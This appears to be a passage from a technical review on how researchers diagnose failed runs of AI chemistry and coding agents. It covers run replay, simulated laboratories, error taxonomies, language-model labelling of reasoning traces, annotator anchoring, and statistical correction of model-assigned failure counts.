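Each of these curves took 331 restarts on average. At five minutes of computing per restart, a curve for one failed chemistry run would take nearly 28 hours. The curves also depend on restoring the run exactly. Pakhomov and Nijkamp saved 24 states of a simulated environment in which tools sometimes fail at random. The restored copies matched the saved data exactly, but their continuations differed from the original run in 9 of the 24 states when tools failed 5% of the time, and in 20 when tools failed 20% of the time.

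The saved data did not include the current position in the sequence of random numbers that decided when a tool would fail. Restoring that position removed every difference between the replays and the original run. The replays had matched one another, so comparing them only with each other would not have revealed the problem. The test used no language model and the final grades stayed the same, so the effect on real audits is unknown. Still, anyone who replays a run should first check that an unchanged replay behaves like the original.

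### Giving the agent a successful start

Ríos-García and colleagues tried a different intervention on their science agents. They ran each task 15 times and saved the successful and failed runs. They then started new runs with part of a saved run already in the conversation, either its first one or two steps or all but its last one or two. The software repeated the saved tool calls so that the environment matched the conversation.

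In workflow tasks, such as training a program to predict the properties of materials, agents beat their usual success rate when they started with just one or two steps from a successful run. Starting with steps from a failed run made little difference. When identifying compounds from spectra, identifying dissolved ions or planning syntheses, agents improved only if they received almost the whole successful run.

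The workflow result shows fairly clearly that the agents could finish the job once they had begun it properly. The result for the other tasks has several possible explanations. The difficult part may come late, when the agent has to interpret its evidence, or the agent may already handle the first steps well, so that supplying them adds nothing. Requesting a hydrogen spectrum, for instance, is an obvious first move. The improvement near the end is also less impressive than it sounds, because a trace that lacks only its last step may already contain the molecule's name. Supplying all the measurements from a successful run without its reasoning would show whether the agent has trouble collecting evidence or using it.

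Ríos-García and colleagues conclude that the weakness lies in the base model and that better scaffolds alone cannot repair it. Their experiment supports only the narrower claim that these particular additions to the conversation did not help the models they tested. They also found that GPT-OSS-120B gave the words and word fragments it chose an average probability of about 76% in the domains where a good start did not help, compared with about 82% in the workflow domains. This lower confidence may not be what makes the failures hard to repair, because the two groups of tasks also differ in length, tools and subject.

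### Why laboratory experiments are hard to replay

A chemist can't take a reagent back out of a flask the way software can return a calculation to an earlier state. If an agent adds too much acid at step 4 and the product decomposes at step 7, testing a smaller amount of acid requires preparing a new sample and repeating the first three steps. The new sample may differ slightly in purity, temperature or timing, and any of these could change the outcome. Many repeats can average out such differences, but each one uses material and instrument time.

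*ChemWorld* (Qiu, Li and Wang, 2026) offers a simulated alternative. Researchers assemble a virtual laboratory from components for reactions, heating, separation, crystallization and other processes. The agent sees the available operations, instruments and measurements, but not the chemical laws or material properties. The software checks each action before and after carrying it out. If the action fails, the software restores the previous state, including the position in the random sequence that supplies measurement noise, and records the cost of the attempt.

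This makes it possible to repeat a sequence of actions exactly, which Qiu and colleagues did in eight test cases. In six pairs of simulated worlds, they also changed one hidden law but kept the task and everything visible to the agent the same. An auditor could use such a pair to test whether an agent relies on its measurements or its expectations. If a standard recipe works in one world and fails in the other, an agent that follows its measurements should try something else where the recipe fails. An agent that repeats the recipe in both worlds is probably relying on its expectations, as Liu and colleagues suspected of the agent in the yield-prediction run.

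Qiu and colleagues do not compare agents or claim that results will transfer to a real laboratory. Exact replay also applies only to the simulated chemistry. The language model's output can differ even when the conversation is identical, so an auditor would still need to run several continuations with and without the change. And a simulator can't reproduce a failure caused by chemistry it leaves out, such as an unexpected impurity.

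### What reading alone can support

Reading a trace can establish that an agent made a chemical error and where. In the isopropyl ester task, for example, a reader can show that the submitted molecule contradicts the spectrum without rerunning the task. Reading can also suggest why the error happened, and researchers need such a hypothesis to know which intervention to try.

Reading a trace can't show what share of the failures a repair would remove. Wang and colleagues judged from the traces that restoring the agent's earlier state would have been enough in 35 of 95 failed runs. Nobody restored those states and continued the runs, so this figure is a forecast. Shen and colleagues calculated how a similar forecast would turn out for their coding agent. Restarting at the point indicated by the measured curves would raise its expected success rate from 44% to 57%. Restarting at the first mistake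 a language model marked would lower it by 3 to 8 percentage points, partly because the models also marked mistakes in runs that were going to succeed.

Suppose a chemist finds a wrong spin state in 40 of 100 failed runs, and a developer changes the tool to set it correctly. Some of the 40 runs contain other errors. Some would have succeeded on a second try with the old tool. Others will get past the spin state and fail later, through mistakes that aren't in the old traces because the agent never got that far. If the developer reruns all 40 tasks with each tool, and 12 succeed with the new one and 4 with the old one, the repair has removed about 8 of the 100 failures.

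## Can language models or rules replace the expert reader?

Liu and colleagues gave an error type to each of the 9,587 failed answers in their benchmark, about 64% of the 15,092 answers that 14 models produced when each attempted every task once. They do not say who or what assigned the types, but the definitions refer only to the artifact and the grader's checks, so a program could do nearly all of the sorting.

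| Error type | What it covers |
|---|---|
| Unusable output | The agent submits nothing, or the grader cannot parse the answer |
| Feasibility misjudged | The agent calls a possible design task impossible, or submits a molecule for an impossible one |
| Requirement violated | The artifact breaks a stated requirement, such as a given molecular formula |
| Inaccurate value | A number is outside the tolerance, or the best yield the agent found is below the best available |
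| Valid but not the reference | The artifact meets the stated requirements but differs from the stored answer |

The most common failure depends on the stage of research. In molecular design, it is a molecule that a neural network predicts won't bind its target protein as required. In synthesis, it is a set of reaction conditions that doesn't match the reference, and in simulation, it is a value outside the tolerance. In the analysis of measurements, it is a molecule with the right formula but the wrong structure.

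The most common failures in synthesis and in analysis are both classed as "valid but not the reference". That label can fit synthesis, where unlisted reaction conditions may work well, but not analysis, where the proposed structure is wrong.

### One error type, six different faults

All the answers in the next table are "inaccurate values". The traces show that the agents went wrong in quite different ways.

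| Model and task | Submitted | Reference | What a reader finds in the trace |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.3, reaction yield | 80% | 0.5% | It considered that an additive might poison the catalyst, then dismissed the idea |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro, another yield | 88% | 1.0% | It searched the computer for files of measured yields, found none, and guessed |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro, energy difference between two shapes of a molecule | 4.50 kcal/mol | about 2.25 kcal/mol | It filled in a missing result by scaling a correction from the other shape |
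| MiMo-V2.6-Flash, reaction energy | +7.0 kcal/mol | −4.8 kcal/mol | Its first calculation used up the computing time, so it had no energies at all |
| GLM-5.3-Flash, acidity (pKa) | 2.6 | 5.03 | It misread where a nitrogen group joins the ring and compared the molecule with the wrong relatives |
| GLM-5.3-Flash, best conditions for a reaction | 49.2% yield | 68.8% yield | It ruled out the best base after a single comparison |

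Each of these faults needs a different fix. The MiMo agent should have run a quick calculation first, while the pKa agent needed to check its reading of the structure. The type in the last row is also badly named, because 49.2% is an accurate measurement and the agent's fault was in how it searched.

A trace can also show that the agent had the information it needed. Qwen3.8-Flash-Next had to identify a molecule whose formula it knew. A tool reported that the agent's preferred structure had a different formula, which ruled that structure out. The agent still ranked it first, as the "most plausible real compound", and put a candidate with the correct formula second. Someone who saw only the submitted structures might conclude that the agent couldn't work out a structure's formula.

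The error type "feasibility misjudged" may not match what the agent believed. Liu and colleagues included seven design tasks that no molecule can satisfy, and the models submitted a molecule in 90 of 98 attempts. Some agents had already concluded that a constraint "cannot be satisfied", so they had judged feasibility correctly but submitted a molecule anyway.

A program can often find more cases of such a pattern, but only after a reader has noticed it. For example, it could flag every run in which a tool reported the wrong formula for a molecule that the agent later ranked first. That would show how common the problem is.

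### How a model labels a trace

A language model can do more than a fixed rule because it can read the agent's reasoning. Ríos-García and colleagues used Claude Sonnet 4.5 in a five-step process to turn 626 ReAct traces into graphs of the agent's reasoning.

1. **Divide the trace.** Software splits the messages into windows of 20, each starting 15 messages after the previous one.
2. **Label the steps.** The model marks hypotheses, tests, judgments, commitments and final answers. Every tool output counts as evidence, and every tool call is either a test or a neutral action, such as copying a file.
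3. **Link the steps.** In a second pass, the model connects the steps. A link can record, for example, that a piece of evidence informs a judgment, that a judgment contradicts a hypothesis, or that one hypothesis replaces another.
4. **Check the result.** For every step and link, the model has to quote the trace word for word and give the message number. Software checks the quotations and removes links of a kind that the rules don't allow.
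5. **Search for patterns.** A program looks for particular arrangements of steps and links.

In the isopropyl ester run, the judgment "So this isn't isopropyl ester" contradicts the agent's hypothesis, and no new hypothesis replaces it. This is the pattern "contradiction without repair".

The quotations make the labels easier to check, but when a quotation isn't an exact match, the software only logs a warning and keeps the label. It logged 20,749 such warnings, 14,200 of them for links. At the rate in the 25 traces that experts later reviewed, all 626 traces would contain only about 10,800 links. Many of the quotations were evidently not exact, but the warning count isn't an error rate, because one link can have several quotations and a stray space may be enough to cause a mismatch.

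The prompts also tell the model not to use outside knowledge and not to "judge or correct the content". The graphs therefore show how an agent connected its claims to its evidence, but not whether its chemistry was right. In one published example, the spectrum shows nine hydrogens on aromatic rings, and the agent infers "a substituted benzene ring". Such a ring has at most five hydrogens, so the molecule must have more than one aromatic ring. The label "untested claim" is fair, but a chemist would also have called the claim incomplete.

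### What does "ignored evidence" count?

The best-known result from these graphs is that agents ignored evidence in 68% of traces. A model assigned the labels behind this figure, which counts every trace containing at least one tool output that the labeling model did not link to any later judgment, hypothesis or commitment.

Long traces have more chances to meet this condition. Suppose each tool output has a 10% chance of having no such link. A trace with five outputs then has a 41% chance of being counted (1 − 0.9⁵), and one with 20 outputs has an 88% chance. This may partly explain why the rate was 81% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and only 35% for GPT-OSS-120B. Claude performed best of the three models in the study, but it also made the most tool calls. One passage in the appendix gives Claude's rate as 88%, with no explanation for the difference.

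The instruction to omit a link when in doubt also raises the count, because "ignored evidence" means that a link is missing, and every link the model overlooks can make an agent look careless. The instruction is sensible when the aim is to show that an agent did something, since the model will invent fewer links. The windows may also raise the count because none contains both message 3 and message 30, so the model may not notice that the agent used an early result much later.

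In their review of 25 traces, the experts could find wrong links but not missing ones. A better test would give chemists the tool outputs that the model left unlinked and ask whether the agent used those outputs.

In the printed example of ignored evidence, Claude Sonnet 4.5 was trying to identify a compound with the formula C₁₈H₁₄O₂, and a tool gave it 20 candidates, including the right one. According to the annotation, the agent never used the list, but it did so at least briefly. Three messages after the tool returned the list, the agent wrote that it was looking back at it and would focus on the candidates with methyl ester groups.

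It then simulated the spectrum of methyl 9-phenanthrenecarboxylate. That molecule is a methyl ester, but its formula is C₁₆H₁₂O₂, so it can't have been on the list. A chemist would probably describe the mistake as testing a molecule with the wrong formula. That description is more specific than "ignored evidence", and a developer could prevent the mistake with a simple check.

None of this shows the agents used evidence well. The 68% may even be too low, since the model can also draw false links. But it can't be read as the share of runs in which a chemist would say the agent ignored its evidence.

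### Who writes the first label?

Most studies don't leave the labelling entirely to a model. Three studies from 2026, none of them about chemistry, divide the work between models and people in different ways. The first, *Failure as a Process* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2026), is about agents that write and run code.

| Study | What models did | What people did |
|---|---|---|
| Zhao and colleagues | One model drafted every label, with evidence | Two people checked each failed run and set the final labels |
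| Jin and colleagues | Three models each named the step that caused the failure | People decided the runs without a majority |
| *Why Agentic Workflows Fail* | One model labelled all the data and suggested labels | One person labelled all the data, and a second labelled a sample blind |

In Zhao and colleagues' study of 1,184 failed runs, Claude Opus 4.6 drafted the annotations. Two annotators then read each complete run, and their Cohen's kappa was between 0.78 and 0.94, depending on the label. This is high for such a difficult task. However, both annotators apparently started from the same draft, which may have raised their agreement, because people tend to stay close to a first suggestion (anchoring).

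Anchoring on a model's draft labels can raise agreement between two people without making either of them better at reading traces. Suppose two people choose between two equally common labels and, without a draft, agree on 70% of runs, for a kappa of 0.40. With a draft, each accepts the model's label in 80% of runs, chosen independently, and decides alone in the others. Both accept the draft in 64% of runs, where they must agree. If they still agree on 70% of the rest, total agreement is 0.64 + 0.36 × 0.70 = 89%, and kappa rises to 0.78.

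Nobody knows how much this happened here, but it could affect the main finding. Zhao and colleagues conclude that 57.9% of the failures began with the agent misusing information it already had, and 32.8% with a lack of knowledge or ability. The two are hard to tell apart. For example, one agent tried to use `sudo`, which runs commands with administrator rights, and got an error that the program could not be found. The agent concluded that it lacked permission.

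The published label is "false premise", a type of misused information. But the agent may not have known what the message meant, in which case "knowledge gap" would be the better label. An annotator who sees either label in a draft has little reason to change it. The simplest test would be to have two other people label some of the runs without seeing the draft.

*Why Agentic Workflows Fail* includes a blind check. For failures collected from GitHub, the first annotator and the model agreed on the type of failure with a kappa of 0.81, compared with 0.65 between the two human annotators. For failures taken from research papers, both kappas were 0.72.

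The GitHub figures could mean that the model labels as well as a trained person, or that its suggestions influenced the first annotator. The second annotator labelled only 150 of the 1,196 GitHub failures and may also have known the codebook less well. We can't tell these explanations apart from the published figures, but if a study had reported only the 0.81, readers wouldn't have known there was anything to explain.

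### Three models that agree can all be wrong

Jin and colleagues needed labels for 1,496 failed runs to train a method for locating errors. They asked GPT-5.5, Gemini 3 Pro Preview and Claude Opus 4.6 to read each run and name the step that caused the failure.

| Outcome of the vote | Runs | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Unanimous | 766 | 51% |
| Two of three | 346 | 23% |
| Decided by people | 384 | 26% |

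This saves time, because people read only the runs on which the models disagreed. But it leaves three quarters of the labels without a human check, including any on which the models made the same mistake.

The failed runs average about 26 steps, so three models picking steps at random would almost never all choose the same one. Something in the trace must explain the agreement, but it may just be the most conspicuous mistake.

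Other models match human labels poorly. Jin and colleagues gave three models whole runs from the Who&When collection, where experts had marked the decisive step. On the easier part, the best model, GPT-5.6 Luna, chose the experts' step 27% of the time, compared with 16% for random guessing. Some of the misses may be due to the experts' labels, since the reviewers in *DoVer* found many of them uncertain.

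The labels from the vote do contain useful information. Jin and colleagues used them to train a method that ranks the steps of a run by how likely each is to have caused the failure, based on a language model's internal activity at each step. It chose the experts' step in 45% of the same runs. Another version reached 91% on a collection where researchers had inserted the errors, after training on other runs from that collection. Success at finding inserted errors is therefore a poor guide to how well a method will find the mistakes agents make on their own.

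Voting helps only if the models make different mistakes. If three models are each right 70% of the time and their errors are independent, the majority is right 78% of the time. If they always make the same errors, they always agree, and the majority is still right only 70% of the time.

Models share mistakes in chemistry. On half of the yield-prediction tasks that Liu and colleagues set, all 14 models missed the measured yield by more than 10 percentage points. Agents also shared mistakes when they had to find good conditions for joining two molecules with a palladium catalyst. They could choose the ligand, a molecule that attaches to the metal and changes how it behaves.

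Triphenylphosphine, a simple ligand, gave the highest average yield in most of these tasks. The three models with the best overall scores began with more specialised ligands, rarely tried triphenylphosphine, and scored below average on these tasks. If a model with the same preference were asked to explain such a failure, it would probably find nothing wrong with the agent's first choice. Many chemists might also miss the problem, but a chemist who looked at the measured yields could find it.

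A model used as an evaluator may rate a convincing answer above a correct one, a risk already seen in the evaluation of ChemCrow published in 2024. Expert chemists preferred ChemCrow's answers to those of GPT-4 without tools, but a GPT-4 evaluator rated the GPT-4 answers higher, apparently because they were fluent and looked complete. Current models have far more knowledge of chemistry than GPT-4 had, so this result is weak evidence of how well they would evaluate answers, but it does show that a model's ratings need to be compared with a chemist's.

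Models are also less accurate at judging a run when they aren't shown how it ends. Zhao and colleagues gave Claude Sonnet 4.6 the opening parts of 600 runs and asked whether each had already passed the point after which the agent never recovered. The model identified only 18% of the runs that had, or 29% when it was also given the task's main requirements. Among failures where the agent had ignored a requirement, this addition raised the rate from 3% to 22%. A model that labels chemistry runs therefore needs the full task, and probably the same tools as a chemist. For instance, a model that could convert a SMILES string into a name would be more likely to detect that an agent had written the wrong string for DMAP.

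### Using a chemist to correct the model's counts

Models still have advantages as readers. They can label every run without months of waiting. A single model with fixed instructions can also apply the same standard to every kind of task, whereas Ríos-García and colleagues had to divide the domains between two experts for their manual labels. However, their labelling model ran at a setting that lets its output vary, so a second pass might have produced somewhat different graphs.

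If a chemist labels a random sample of the same runs without seeing the model's labels, researchers can correct the model's totals. Let *o* be the share of runs in which the model reports an error, *s* the share of real cases it detects, and *f* the share of other runs it wrongly flags. The true share *p* is then

p = (o − f) / (s − f).

Suppose a model reports ignored evidence in 68% of traces and detects 90% of the real cases. If it also wrongly flags 30% of the other traces, the true share is (0.68 − 0.30)/(0.90 − 0.30) = 63%. If it wrongly flags 50% of them, the true share is 45%. The sample has to include runs on which several models agreed, because checking those runs is the only way to find mistakes the models share. Researchers also need to measure the detection and false-flag rates separately for each agent they compare, because a model may be more accurate on one agent's writing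 style than on another's.

When errors are rare, a model is more useful for choosing which protocols the chemist reads than for counting errors. Suppose 10 of 1,000 protocols contain a dangerous instruction, and a model flags nine of them along with 5% of the safe ones. The chemist would then read about 59 protocols instead of 1,000. Only nine of those would be dangerous, so the number flagged would be almost six times the true number of dangerous protocols, and the model would still miss one.
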